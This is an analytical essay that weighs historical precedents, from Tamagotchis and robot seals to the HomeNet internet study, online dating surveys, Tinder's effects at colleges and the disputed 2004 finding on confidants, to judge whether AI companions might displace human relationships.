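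The Tamagotchi, which the Japanese toy company Bandai launched in 1996, was a plastic egg with a tiny screen, three buttons and a digital pet that beeped for food and attention and died if neglected. Bandai sold tens of millions within a few years. Some schools banned them because children were tending their pets in class, and some owners posted memorials online when their pets died. The Tamagotchi suggests that very simple technology, even without conversation, can engage people's wish to look after someone. De Freitas thinks AI companions also draw on this wish. The first craze faded within a few years, and the stories about it don't show whether children saw less of their friends during it.

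The evidence on companion robots is better, because researchers tested them in randomized trials with older people. The most studied is Paro, a furry robot seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke or speak to it. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013) followed 40 residents of a New Zealand care home for 12 weeks. Those who had two sessions a week with Paro became less lonely than those who kept to the usual activities. Residents also talked to each other about the seal more than about the home's dog. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from other people, in which case Paro was partly a complement to human company.

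Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a larger trial to test how much the robotics mattered. They assigned 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes to Paro, to the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or to usual care. Paro improved mood and agitation somewhat compared with usual care on some measures. Its only advantage over the switched-off seal was that residents engaged with it more. The trial did not measure loneliness, and its participants differ greatly from a 25-year-old using Replika.

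An earlier trial by Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008) compared Sony's robot dog AIBO with a real dog among 38 care-home residents. Both reduced loneliness compared with no visits, and the researchers found no difference between them. But with about a dozen people in each group, they could have detected only a very large difference. None of these trials is much help in predicting whether artificial companions will displace human company, because care-home residents often have little of it already.

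### Levy's forecasts of love and marriage with robots

David Levy, a British chess master and expert on AI, forecast in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) that by around 2050 love with robots would be as normal as love between humans. In an interview that year he also predicted that Massachusetts would be the first place to legalise marriage with robots, around the same time. Levy reasoned partly from similar cases. People already loved pets, grieved for Tamagotchis and fell in love online with people they had never met. Marriage law had also changed before, and Massachusetts had recently become the first US state to allow same-sex marriage.

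Nineteen of the 43 years in Levy's forecast have passed. Some people now describe a chatbot as a partner, so he was right that affection for machines would extend to romance. He expected it to involve robots with humanlike bodies, but it has mostly come through text and voice on a phone. Love for machines is still far from being as normal as love between people, although "normal" is vague enough that supporters and critics could disagree even in 2050 about whether his forecast came true.

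The marriage forecast is easier to check. Neither Massachusetts nor any other state has legalised such marriages. In 2018 a Japanese man, Akihiko Kondo, held a wedding with a hologram of the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, but it had no legal force. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from marrying. Levy's forecast still has 24 years to run, but so far people's feelings about machines have changed much faster than the law. Even if both of his forecasts come true, they will not show whether people who love a machine see less of other people.

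### Group activity and close friends

The television evidence supports a forecast of fewer club meetings more strongly than a forecast of fewer close friends. This may only reflect what researchers measured, since group meetings are easier to count than how often people confide in each other. But acquaintances may also be easier to replace. Lotun and colleagues asked 1,688 YouTube viewers, and then 501 of the adults they had screened, how well different relationships met their emotional needs. In both studies, people rated a strong parasocial relationship above an acquaintance and below someone close. If people first give up the company that a screen can most nearly match, they are more likely to lose touch with a neighbour from a savings club than with a best friend.

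These ratings measure people's beliefs and don't show that anyone dropped an acquaintance. AI companions might also compete with closer relationships. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, although ChatGPT users in a similar survey ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Television's record therefore supports forecasting modest losses in group activity if AI companions take up people's evenings, but a forecast that people will lose close friends needs other evidence.

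## The home internet of the 1990s: an early warning that faded

When Robert Kraut, a social psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, began studying the home internet in 1995, he did not know whether people would use it mainly to communicate, like a telephone, or for entertainment, like a television. In the HomeNet study, he and his colleagues found that families in Pittsburgh used it mainly to communicate, yet those who used it most became slightly lonelier. Within three years, most of the harm had disappeared from their data. HomeNet is therefore a useful precedent for asking whether early findings about AI companions will last.

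### What the HomeNet researchers did

In 1995 and 1996 Kraut's team gave Pittsburgh families a computer and internet access. They recruited the families through four high-school journalism programmes and four community development organisations (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001, *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*). Software logged each person's hours online, emails and website visits. Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, depression and stress before they went online and again in May 1997. They also estimated the size of their social circles and how many minutes a day they spent with each family member.

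Published accounts give different sizes for the study, mostly because the researchers analysed different subsets of people. According to Zinberg's *Bad News From Cyberspace?* (1998), the team gave internet access to 256 people in 93 families. The main report, *Internet paradox* (1998), covers 169 people in 73 households. A later follow-up covers 208 people from the 93 families who completed at least two of three surveys. *Information and Communication* (Kraut, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 1999) covers the first year online of 229 people in 110 households.

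Everyone in the study had the internet, so the researchers compared heavier users with lighter ones, controlling for how lonely each person had been at the start. As in any panel study, this adjustment doesn't account for other changes in people's lives.

The effects were small. The average participant's local circle, the people they saw face to face, shrank from about 24 people to 23. Harmon (1998) reported in *Researchers Find Sad, Lonely World in Cyberspace* that each extra hour online per week was associated with a rise of 0.03 points on a depression scale from 0 to 3, a rise of 0.02 points, or 0.4%, on the loneliness scale, and a loss of 2.7 people from a total social circle that averaged 66.

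That last figure shows why it is risky to extend such results to heavy users. Sara Kiesler, one of the lead researchers, described the effects as linear, meaning that each additional hour did the same harm. At that rate, someone online for ten hours a week would lose 27 of 66 people, which is hard to believe.

Kraut's team called the result a paradox because communication usually does people good. In a Q&A that the Markle Foundation published, Kraut suggested that the problem was one kind of human contact displacing another. Online contact was easier to get than a dinner party or a club meeting, but probably of lower quality, so "the easy is driving out the good".

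### How a small effect became a front-page story

On 30 August 1998 Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Reveals Negative Potential of Heavy Internet Use* announced that the internet could make people "socially isolated, lonely and depressed". The same day the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". Salon's *Let's Get This Straight* (1998) mocked the headline for making Pittsburgh sound like the home of a remote tribe. Other newspapers followed with similar headlines, and Columbia University's *Online blues?* lists "Caught in a Net of Loneliness?" from the *Des Moines Register* and "Cyberspace: Lonely Out There" from the *Raleigh News and Observer*.

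Harmon's article was more careful than its headline. It explained that the effects were not large, that the participants were not a random sample, and that some unmeasured factor might have both increased internet use and reduced social contact. Several participants Harmon spoke to were surprised. A rabbi said the internet had kept him connected to other rabbis, but admitted that his wife sometimes resented his going off to use it. His 17-year-old daughter had spent an hour or more a day online at first, but the chat rooms had become repetitive.

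Kraut responded to such testimony by saying that people can report what they do online but not what they would have done instead. He enjoyed emailing colleagues from his old job, for instance, but couldn't tell whether the emails had kept him from making friends at his new one. The same problem applies when people say they have lost nothing by using Replika.

The researchers also forecast better than the headline writers. When Kraut was asked in 1998 whether the results would hold in other periods, with more isolated people or different services, he said, "We doubt it." Kiesler said one of the team's next questions was whether the harms would fade as people became less enamoured of the internet.

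### The objections

Critics replied within days. In *Critics Pick Apart Study on Internet and Depression* (Caruso, 1998), Donna Hoffman, who edited the journal *Marketing Science*, said she would have rejected the paper. Her main complaints were that it had no control group and that the researchers had not selected participants at random. Kraut replied that they had started with a control group but could not get its members to keep filling in questionnaires. He said he had deliberately chosen people from the same schools and organisations to see whether their existing relationships changed.

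Because the families weren't randomly selected, we can't assume that the results apply to other Americans, though they could still be correct for these families. A control group would have shown how much people's social lives change anyway over a year or two. Comparing heavy with light users already accounts for changes that affect everyone equally, but not for the reasons some people became heavy users. To account for those, the researchers needed to assign internet access at random.

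Leaving home may have confounded the results. Some of the students finished school during the study, went to college and set up email lists to keep in touch. Moving away could cause a student to lose local friends, feel lonely and send more email. The participants also began with stronger social ties than most people, as Kiesler and colleagues later acknowledged, so their ties had more room to weaken.

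Zinberg thought the study was seriously flawed but credited the researchers with publishing a result they had not expected and their sponsors, including Apple and Intel, would not have wanted. The researchers therefore probably didn't slant the result deliberately, but it could still be due to chance or to other changes in participants' lives, such as a student's move to college.

*In Defense of the Internet* (Shaw and Gant, 2002) tested the opposite hypothesis. Forty students each held five online chats with an anonymous partner over roughly four to eight weeks, and their loneliness and depression fell. Like HomeNet, the study had no comparison group, so the students might have become less lonely without the chats. The lack of a control group is therefore not a reason to dismiss HomeNet's findings while accepting these.

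### The follow-up and the new buyers

Kraut's team surveyed the original families again in February 1998, two to three years after they first went online. They also used newspaper advertisements to recruit a new sample of people who had recently bought a computer or a television, and surveyed them three times between February 1998 and February 1999. Kiesler and colleagues count 446 eligible people in 216 households, while the abstract of *Internet Paradox Revisited*, the journal article on the same research, gives 406. The table shows what was associated with heavier internet use in each group.

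| Outcome | Original families, first 12–18 months | Original families, over 2–3 years | New buyers, 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local and distant social circles | Shrank | No overall effect | Grew |
| Contact with family | Fell | No overall effect | Face-to-face contact with family and friends rose |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no further link | Fell for extraverts, rose for introverts |
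| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell | No overall effect reported |
| Stress | Rose | Rose | Rose slightly |

In the follow-up's later period, heavier internet use no longer predicted further increases in loneliness, but this doesn't mean that people who had become lonelier recovered. Depressive symptoms did reverse direction. Stress kept rising with use, and Kraut guessed in Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001) that the internet had become one more thing on people's to-do lists.

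Among the new buyers, people who were one SD apart in internet use differed by 0.12 SD in the growth of their local circle and 0.09 SD in that of face-to-face contact. As households gained access, watching television was the only home activity that declined overall. Heavier users also became less keen to stay in Pittsburgh and slightly less knowledgeable about it.

The new study was meant to be a proper experiment. The researchers offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half $225. But after six months 94% of the first group had internet access and so did 84% of the second, who had simply gone and got it themselves. If internet access changed loneliness by 0.1 SD, the difference between the groups would have been only

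0.1 × (0.94 − 0.84) = 0.01 SD

Detecting that would take more than 300,000 people. The team gave up on the comparison and went back to studying how heavier users differed from lighter ones. A trial that withholds AI companions from a control group could fail in the same way, since anyone in that group can download one.

The positive findings from the new buyers therefore have some of the same weaknesses as the negative findings from the original families. They are weaker in one respect, because they rely on self-reported internet use, which correlated with the logs at only 0.42 to 0.55. The researchers also measured use over the same period as the outcomes, so people whose social lives were already expanding may have gone online more as a result.

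British time diaries gave results similar to those for the new buyers. The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny had 1,000 households keep diaries for a week in each of three years from 1999, as Science News' *The Social Net* reports. People who first went online during the study spent much more time on sociable leisure, such as eating out. Gershuny suspected that the internet made going out easier to arrange, as Fischer had concluded the telephone did. But the question was not settled, because a survey by Norman Nie at Stanford found that people who spent more time online reported less face-to-face contact.

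### Extraverts gained and introverts lost

Kraut's team found that extraverts among the new buyers gained more from the internet than introverts did, a difference hidden by the group's average. They called this pattern "rich get richer". It was plausible beforehand that extraverts would gain more, because they might use the internet to see more of the friends they already had. But it was also plausible that introverts would, because the internet offered them company they could not easily find nearby.

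Extraverts who used the internet more tended to become less lonely and gain self-esteem, while introverts who used it more tended to become lonelier and lose self-esteem. The difference was modest. If use was unrelated to loneliness for someone of average extraversion, the team's estimate implies that one standard deviation (SD) more use was associated with 0.08 SD less loneliness for someone one SD above average in extraversion, and 0.08 SD more for someone one SD below.

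The abstract of *Internet Paradox Revisited* says that people with little social support also did worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. Kiesler and colleagues found significant differences by level of support only in family communication and computer skill, not in loneliness.

Katelyn McKenna, a psychologist at New York University, found signs that the internet could also help people who struggle in person. Science News describes her survey of 568 people who posted in online discussion groups. Most had made friends there and later telephoned and met them, especially those who felt better able to show their true selves online. But McKenna surveyed people who were still posting, so she would have missed anyone who had tried a group, found no friends and left. Her results show that some reserved people benefited, but introverts could still have been worse off on average.

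### Why the harm may have faded

Perhaps the families learned to use the internet better, as the rabbi's daughter did when she tired of chat rooms. Their friends may also have joined them online. Pew Research Center's *The Internet Circa 1998* (2007) reports that 23% of American adults went online in 1996 and 41% in 1998. The internet also changed, with instant messaging and much more local information. Alternatively, the original result may have been partly due to chance.

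The follow-up can't separate these explanations because the families gained experience while their friends were joining and the services were improving. If the early harm faded only because people gained experience, the new buyers who came online in 1998 should have suffered it too, but on average they didn't. This is some evidence that learning isn't the whole explanation, though the new sample had fewer computer novices than the old one.

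Kraut's team favoured the explanation that the internet had become a more hospitable place. They had partly anticipated this, which counts in the explanation's favour. In 1998 Kiesler said that email did little for close local relationships because too few of people's friends and relatives had it. But more friends came online at the same time as services improved, so we can't tell from these studies which mattered more. To find out, researchers would have needed to compare families whose friends joined early with similar families whose friends joined late.

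*The Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* (2004) followed 117 low-income adults, new to the internet at home, for 16 months and logged their use. Many of them probably had few friends online, much like the original families, yet heavier users became no more depressed or stressed than lighter users and kept as many close friends. But participants sent only about three emails a week, so they may have talked too little online to displace other conversation. With 117 people, the researchers could also reliably detect only correlations of about 0.26 or more.

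Chance deserves more weight than it usually gets in accounts of HomeNet. Kraut argued that the changes were too big to be accidental. But with 169 people, a simple correlation has to reach about

1.96 ÷ √169 ≈ 0.15

to count as statistically significant. If the true figure was 0.1, the study could have produced a significant result only by overestimating it by half. Nor do six bad outcomes amount to six confirmations, since lonely people also tend to be depressed and to have fewer friends. The contrast between the two periods in the follow-up was statistically significant, but it reuses the early results, so an unlucky first year would make the recovery look larger as well.

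Home internet use most likely did a small early harm, somewhat exaggerated by chance, which shrank as the internet became more useful for reaching people one already knew. If so, HomeNet is less reassuring about AI companions than it first seems. Email became more useful for friendship each time another friend got an account, but Replika doesn't become a way to reach friends when they start using it. Any harm from AI companions could still fade as users learn better habits or lose interest, but HomeNet provides the least support for those explanations of why the early harm shrank.

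## Online dating: friends lost their role, couples changed less than feared

People used the telephone and the home internet mostly to reach those they already knew. Online dating introduces strangers, and its history in the United States shows that a technology can take over something friends and family used to do. Far more couples there now meet online than through friends. Yet couples who meet online seem to stay together about as long as other couples, and the move away from early marriage began long before dating apps.

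### What people predicted

The belief that online dating would stay marginal seems to have been more an attitude than a published forecast. In Scientific American's *Meeting Your Spouse Online May Lead to A Better Marriage* (2013), the psychologist John Cacioppo recalled that a decade earlier people had looked down on anyone who had to find dates online. There were also sensible reasons to expect online dating's growth to be limited, since most heterosexual people already met possible partners at work, at college or through friends, and it is easier to judge someone in person than from a profile.

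Other critics expected online dating to succeed and do harm. The writers Sherry Turkle and Dan Slater argued that a seemingly endless supply of alternatives would weaken people's commitment to their partners. The Stanford sociologist Michael Rosenfeld recounts an example from Turkle in *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet* (2017). A man called Danny left his girlfriend because he might find someone more attractive online, but he went on a few dates and found no one better.

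The theory behind this worry, choice overload, draws heavily on a supermarket experiment. When shoppers could sample 6 jams, 30% used a coupon to buy some, compared with 3% when there were 24. But the experimenters had left out the most popular flavours, and a later review of many such studies found no overall effect. Critics could also cite an informal 2002 survey of divorce lawyers, in which 68% of divorce cases involved someone who had met a new love online, but this is weak evidence because divorce lawyers don't see the couples who stay together.

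Phone apps made the fears stronger. On Tinder, which launched in 2012, users swipe right on profiles they like, and two people can message each other only if both have swiped right. By 2015 *Vanity Fair* was writing about a "dating apocalypse" in which casual sex would replace commitment.

Many scholars made a less dramatic prediction, that the internet would mainly reinforce existing social circles, as Fischer had found the telephone did. They expected friends to keep introducing their friends to each other, only more efficiently, through sites such as Facebook. This was the most careful of the predictions and the only one with a well-studied precedent.

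### How Americans meet their partners

The best evidence comes from the How Couples Meet and Stay Together surveys, which Rosenfeld and his colleagues began in 2009 with 4,002 American adults, 3,009 of whom had a partner. Participants wrote about how they met their partners, and the researchers recorded every way of meeting they mentioned. *Searching for a Mate* (Rosenfeld and Thomas, 2012) analysed the first survey, and *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) added a national survey from 2017. The table shows how heterosexual couples met, grouped by when they met.

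| How they met | Around 1940 | Late 2000s | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 0% | 22% | 39% |
| Through friends | 21% | Under 30% | 20% |
| Through family | 25% | Under 10% | 7% |
| At primary or secondary school | 21% | Under 5% | 5% |

The share of couples introduced by friends peaked at almost 40% around 1990. Hardly anyone met a partner online before 1995, but by about 2013 more couples met online than through friends. The apparent rise in couples meeting at bars and restaurants was due only to the many couples who had met online and then first saw each other in person there.

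The online share has probably kept rising. Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026), in *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, use later waves of the same surveys and put the share at over 40% by 2021. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2025), in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, report 50% for American couples who got together in 2023. But they recruited only about 200 people per country, so very few of their American couples can have formed that year.

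Rosenfeld and colleagues call the change disintermediation, meaning that go-betweens lose their role. In the 2017 survey, 89% of couples who had met online had been complete strangers before. The share of online couples who had any help, such as a friend forwarding a promising profile, fell from 11.2% in the 2009 survey to 3.7% in the 2017 one.

These results refute the prediction that online dating would reinforce introductions by friends. The surveys counted a couple whose friend had forwarded a profile as meeting both online and through friends, so online meetings could have risen to 39% while the share of couples who met through friends stayed the same. Instead, that share fell by about half from its peak.

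A falling share doesn't by itself prove that friends made fewer introductions. Suppose that friends introduce 30 couples in every 100, and the internet then creates 15 couples who would otherwise have stayed single. The share for friends drops to

30 ÷ 115 ≈ 26%

although they introduce as many couples as before. However, Rosenfeld and Thomas found that the proportion of heterosexual adults with a partner was flat in the internet's first 15 years or so. The internet seems to have changed how couples met without adding many couples, so friends probably did make fewer introductions. It can't explain the whole table, because meeting through family and at school had been declining since the 1940s.

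The scholars were right about the telephone but wrong to use it as a guide to dating. Rosenfeld and Thomas point out that a telephone book could help someone find a plumber, but not a single person of the right age who shared their religion. A dating site can search millions of strangers for such a person. It also gives privacy to people who don't want their mother or friends to know whom they are looking for, and it lets them block a rude stranger more easily than they could avoid a friend's friend. The forecast failed because it relied on communication, which the telephone and the internet had in common, and overlooked search, which only the internet made easy.

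Friends lost some influence over each other's love lives, since they used to vouch for the people they introduced. The surveys don't show whether friendships weakened as a result. Someone who meets a partner on Tinder may still spend hours discussing the match with friends.

### The false plateau

In the 2009 survey, 3.9% of the couples who met between 1994 and 1998 had met online, according to *Internet access and partnership formation in the United States*. The share reached about 22% by 2005 and was about the same in 2009. Rosenfeld and Thomas called this "what appears to be a plateau", but added that the internet could eventually overtake friends as a way to meet partners, which it did about a year after they published.

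A limit was plausible in 2009 because dating sites usually required people to sit at a computer and fill in a long questionnaire, and most of those willing to do so may already have signed up. Smartphones removed much of that effort and could suggest people nearby. Match.com, eHarmony and Plenty of Fish launched phone apps in 2010, and Tinder added swiping in 2013. Between spring 2013 and summer 2015, the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who had tried online dating rose from 10% to 27%, while it changed much less in other age groups.

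Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate that phone apps accounted for at least half of the growth in meeting online between 2010 and 2017. That is at least

(39 − 22) ÷ 2 = 8.5 percentage points

Other kinds of online meeting may therefore have grown by several points as well, and the plateau might have ended more slowly without smartphones.

More than 60% of same-sex couples who met in 2008 and 2009 had met online, and the figure for 2017 was only about 65%. Possible partners are harder for them to find offline, so they had the most to gain from a better search, and most had switched before the apps arrived. Among heterosexual couples, the websites had reached the people they suited, and the more convenient apps then reached many others. If the use of AI companions levels off, forecasters should check whether the products have reached most of the people who would want one, or only those whom the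 current versions suit, before concluding that demand has run out.

### Whether couples who met online are less stable

Three large studies compare couples who met online with couples who met offline, and their results appear to conflict. Cacioppo's team surveyed 19,131 Americans who married between 2005 and 2012, more than a third of whom had met their spouse online. The University of Chicago's *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages* reports that the dating company eHarmony commissioned the survey and paid Cacioppo as an adviser. The company agreed beforehand not to interfere with publication, and independent statisticians oversaw the analysis.

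In a 2017 article, Rosenfeld followed 1,341 people from the first How Couples Meet survey until 2015. All had met their partners between 1995 and early 2009. Kowal and colleagues surveyed 6,646 partnered people across 50 countries in 2024, and compared those whose relationships had begun in 2010 or later. The figures for Cacioppo's survey are from *Marital satisfaction and break-ups differ across on-line and off-line meeting venues*, published by The Journalist's Resource.

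| Outcome (met online / met offline) | Americans married 2005–12 | American couples who met 1995–2009 | Couples in 50 countries, together since 2010 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ups | 5.96% / 7.67% | 7.0% / 7.3% a year, not a significant difference | Not measured |
| Satisfaction | 5.64 / 5.48 out of 7 | Not part of this analysis | 4.20 / 4.28 out of 5 |

Rosenfeld found no difference in the odds of breaking up between people who had met their partners online and those who had met offline, once he left out couples from before the internet and allowed for the length of the relationship. The unadjusted data appear to support the critics' fears, with the odds of breaking up about 2.5 times as high for people who had met online. But those people had been with their partners for 4.4 years on average, compared with 19.1 years for people who had met offline, and new relationships of every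 kind are more likely to end.

Rosenfeld also found that couples who had met through dating sites married sooner. Among couples who stayed together, about half of those who had met through dating sites married within three or four years, while it took more than ten years for half of those who had met offline to marry. Only 13 of the marriages in this comparison came from dating sites, but a larger set of 814 earlier marriages showed the same pattern. Rosenfeld warns that people eager to marry may choose dating sites, so the sites themselves may not have led couples to marry sooner.

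The break-up results are compatible. Cacioppo's percentages imply that the odds of a break-up for people who met online, divided by the odds for people who met offline, were

(5.96 ÷ 94.04) ÷ (7.67 ÷ 92.33) ≈ 0.76

where 1 would mean no difference. Rosenfeld's estimate was 0.96, with a margin of error from 0.66 to 1.39. His data therefore fit the small benefit that Cacioppo's team found, no effect at all, or a moderate harm.

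The satisfaction results point in opposite directions, but both gaps are tiny, about 3% of the scale's range in Cacioppo's survey and 2% in the 50 countries. Kowal and colleagues call their differences small to medium and report a satisfaction gap of 0.43 SD, which is inconsistent with their averages. A gap of 0.08 points equals 0.43 SD only if the SD is about 0.19, but whole-number answers that average 4.28 must have an SD of at least 0.45. Their regression gives a gap of about 0.09 SD, which fits the averages much better.

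Kowal and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from Cacioppo's, including that swiping has replaced careful profiles and matching. But they asked only whether people had met online or "in a traditional way", so they couldn't separate Tinder from dating sites or social media. The gap was clearest among people over about 33 and didn't depend significantly on how long couples had been together. If swiping were responsible, one might expect a larger gap among younger people and newer couples. The 2017 How Couples Meet survey covers Tinder's first years, and in it Rosenfeld and colleagues found no link between how couples met and whether they broke up, once they allowed for the decade.

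Changes in who meets online seem a more likely explanation. In Cacioppo's survey, people who had met online were better educated and more likely to have a job, but in the 50 countries they rated their own social and economic position lower than other people did. Both teams adjusted for such differences, but the reversal suggests that the two groups also differed in ways neither team measured, such as how much they wanted a lasting relationship. Kowal and colleagues note that early users more often sought a partner for life.

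The samples differ too. Married Americans are a more committed group than everyone with a partner in 50 countries, and Kowal's team could question only couples who were still together. With gaps this small, any of these differences could reverse the direction of the effect. The strong prediction that endless choice would make couples unstable has therefore failed, but a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

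In 2017 Rosenfeld thought it "very unlikely" that the internet had begun to do social harm since 2009, because he had found none among couples who met before then. His forecast looks right so far for the stability of couples. But he was extending results from dating websites to phone apps, and a study of Tinder suggests that this was too sweeping.

### What Tinder changed at American colleges

App stores made Tinder available everywhere at once, which would normally rule out a rollout study. Büyükeren and colleagues got around this by using the founders' promotion of the app through fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at American colleges. Some fraternity parties required guests to download Tinder to get in. Tinder's representative at Tufts University estimated in 2013 that 80% of club members there used the app, compared with 40% of all undergraduates.

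The researchers compared members with other students at the same college in the same semester, before and after the summer of 2013, when Tinder took off. For each outcome, the estimated effect is

(change among members) − (change among other students)

This removes the influence of anything that affected all students at a college equally. The data consist of about 1.1 million responses from full-time undergraduates at some 500 colleges to a health survey that ran from 2008 to 2019.

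| Outcome | Average, all students | Extra change among members |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.49 | +0.22 |
| Had sex in the past year | 67% | +3.1 points |
| In a relationship | 47% | +0.4 points, not significant |
| Living with a partner | 11% | −0.3 points, not significant |
| Sexually assaulted in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 points |
| Chlamydia in the past year | 1.3% | +0.6 points |
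| Felt very lonely in the past month | 39% | −1.0 point |

The increase in partners was 0.08 SD, but this compares two groups that both used Tinder to some extent. If 40 percentage points more of the members took it up, the effect on those who did would be about

0.077 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.19 SD

That figure depends on one representative's guess about one university, so it gives only a rough idea of the size.

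Tinder also made sexual activity more unequal. The share of students with at least one partner rose by about 5% of its average level, while the share with more than eight rose by about 35%, from a base of 1.7%. The increases were larger for men. This resembles the rich-get-richer pattern among HomeNet's new buyers, except that the least active students didn't lose out, since the share with no partner fell.

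The most serious harm is the rise in reported assaults, which equals more than a fifth of the average rate. Some of the rise could reflect greater willingness to report, for example if campaigns against assault reached sorority members more than other students. Büyükeren and colleagues doubt that misreporting explains their results, since the survey was anonymous and rates of skipped questions barely changed. More testing probably explains part of the rise in chlamydia, because HIV tests also became more common.

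Members' mental health improved slightly, by 0.03 SD, and the gains were clearer for women than for men. The researchers guess that romantic attention made people feel better about themselves. Loneliness fell by about 0.02 SD, which is also small but counts against the idea that swiping through strangers left students lonelier.

Club members aren't typical students, so the researchers also compared whole colleges, using the share of students in a fraternity or sorority to measure exposure to Tinder. Sexual activity rose more where that share was higher. But the rise in assaults was smaller, and neither it nor the improvement in mental health was still statistically significant. Living with a partner, which had not changed among members, became more common. It is unclear whether Tinder helped students form lasting relationships, but neither comparison suggests that it prevented them. Apps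 did increase casual sex, as the critics predicted, but at least for students this did not come at the expense of relationships.

### Whether apps explain the fall in marriage

Americans marry much later than they used to. *American family life has changed dramatically in 50 years* (McFall, 2026) reports Census Bureau median ages at first marriage of 30.5 for men and 28.6 for women in 2026, up from 23.8 and 21.3 in 1976. The trend extends to Singapore, where the share of women aged 25 to 29 who were single rose from 69% in 2020 to 73.4% in 2025, according to *More young Singapore residents aged 25 to 34 staying single* (Shafeeq, 2026).

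The Institute for Family Studies, an American research group that promotes marriage, counted 30.4 million single men aged 18 to 39 in 2025, as Hart (2026) reports in *Number of Single Men in U.S. Reaches Record High*. The institute's count for 2000 was 20.7 million. Campbell (2026), in *America has 30 million single young men. Even Utah is feeling it*, describes this as nearly doubling, but the increase is about 47%. The number of husbands in the same age group fell from 18.1 million to 15.4 million, so the single share of the two groups rose as follows:

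2000: 20.7 ÷ (20.7 + 18.1) ≈ 53%

2025: 30.4 ÷ (30.4 + 15.4) ≈ 66%

"Single" here may mean unmarried, which would include men who live with a girlfriend or boyfriend. Hays (2026), in *Most U.S. adults have lived with a romantic partner*, finds that about three-quarters of Americans in their late 30s or early 40s have at some point lived with a partner they weren't married to. Some of the fall in marriage is therefore due to couples living together without marrying, so the marriage figures overstate the decline in partnering.

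People were already marrying later in the twentieth century, so dating apps can't have started the trend, though they are a popular explanation for it. Gurney (2026), in *Here's How We Can Turn the Tide on the Dating Recession*, complains that society has left courtship almost entirely to "commercial algorithms and hookup culture". In the internet's early years, the national rate of partnering among heterosexual adults stayed flat. Rosenfeld and Thomas had expected it to rise because searching had become easier, and adults with internet access at home were more likely to have a partner. An advantage for individual users can therefore fail to appear in the population as a whole.

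The case that apps reduced sexual activity is even weaker. In 2019, the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues documented a decline in sexual activity among young Americans, and several newspapers linked it to apps. Büyükeren and colleagues conclude that apps "are not to blame", because sexual activity rose among the students with the most exposure to Tinder. Among other students, the average number of partners showed no clear trend between 2008 and 2019. The study covered only undergraduates, and the effect could differ for a 35-year-old who has used apps for ten years.

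Apps could still have contributed to later marriage. Economic models of dating predict that when search becomes easier, people will try more partners before settling on one, and the Tinder results fit this. That could delay weddings without reducing sex or leaving more people permanently alone. Someone who was 20 when Tinder took off is now about 33, past the median age at first marriage, so researchers could now check whether the gap in marriage age between fraternity or sorority members and their classmates has widened since the years before Tinder. Until they do, forecasters should expect marriage to keep getting later for reasons that have little to do with apps, and shouldn't count a further delay as evidence that AI partners are replacing human ones.

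## Social platforms and smartphones: small average effects and a long dispute

In June 2006, three American sociologists reported that the share of Americans with nobody to confide in had more than doubled since 1985. Facebook was not yet open to the general public and the iPhone was a year away, but the finding influenced how people talked about both. Much of the reported increase probably came from how interviewers ran the survey. Better studies have since found that social platforms slightly worsen people's mood on average. Researchers still dispute whether the platforms have done more serious harm to teenagers, and why Americans now spend much less time with friends than they did in 2003.

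### The missing confidants

In 1985 and 2004, the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults, asked people to name those with whom they had discussed important matters in the past six months. *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) compared the answers of about 1,500 people in each year. The share who named nobody rose from 10.0% to 24.6%. The average number of confidants fell from 2.94 to 2.08, or about 0.43 SD, which is far larger than most of the effects in this field. The paper reported that the number of people with no confidant had "nearly tripled", which fits the authors' later corrected figures better than the original ones.

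They suspected that technology was partly responsible. Mobile phones and the internet might help people keep up a wide range of looser ties, and even arrange to meet at a restaurant, but make visits at home less likely. They presented this as speculation and said they were "cautious (perhaps even skeptical)" about the size of the change. The *New York Times* ran the story under the headline "The Lonely American Just Got a Bit Lonelier".

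Claude Fischer, the historian of the telephone, did not believe the result. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009) he argued that nothing else in American social life had changed nearly as much over those years. Other answers in the same survey also contradicted it:

- In 2002 only about 5% of people lacked a friend or relative with whom they felt close enough to discuss personal problems, even though the question left out colleagues and anyone they lived with.
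- In 2004, 80% of those who named no confidant also said that they kept in contact with at least three friends or relatives outside home and work.
- About 22% of married people in 2004 named nobody, not even their spouse, compared with about 5% in the 1980s.

The oddest figures are for people who were married, had a postgraduate degree and struck the interviewer as friendly. All 102 such people in the 1980s surveys named a confidant, but 18% of the 88 in 2004 named none. It is hard to think of a social change that would isolate this group in particular.

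### How the survey probably went wrong

Naming a confidant makes the interview longer, because the interviewer then asks about that person's age, sex, race and education, how the respondent knows them, and more. These questions came early in the 1985 interview but near the end in 2004, straight after a section on clubs and other organisations. Respondents who said they belonged to one could be asked for its address, its telephone number and the name of one of its leaders. By the time they were asked about confidants, people had learned that a positive answer brought more questions, which they could avoid by answering "no one".

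Survey researchers call this a training effect, and Fischer thought it was a leading but incomplete explanation. People who belonged to no organisations were not asked the tiresome follow-up questions, yet 34% of them named no confidant in 2004, compared with 8% in 1987. The survey's staff also found that 41 people who refused to answer had been miscoded as "no names". Correcting this changed the estimated share of people with no confidant only slightly, to 8.1% in 1985 and 22.6% in 2004.

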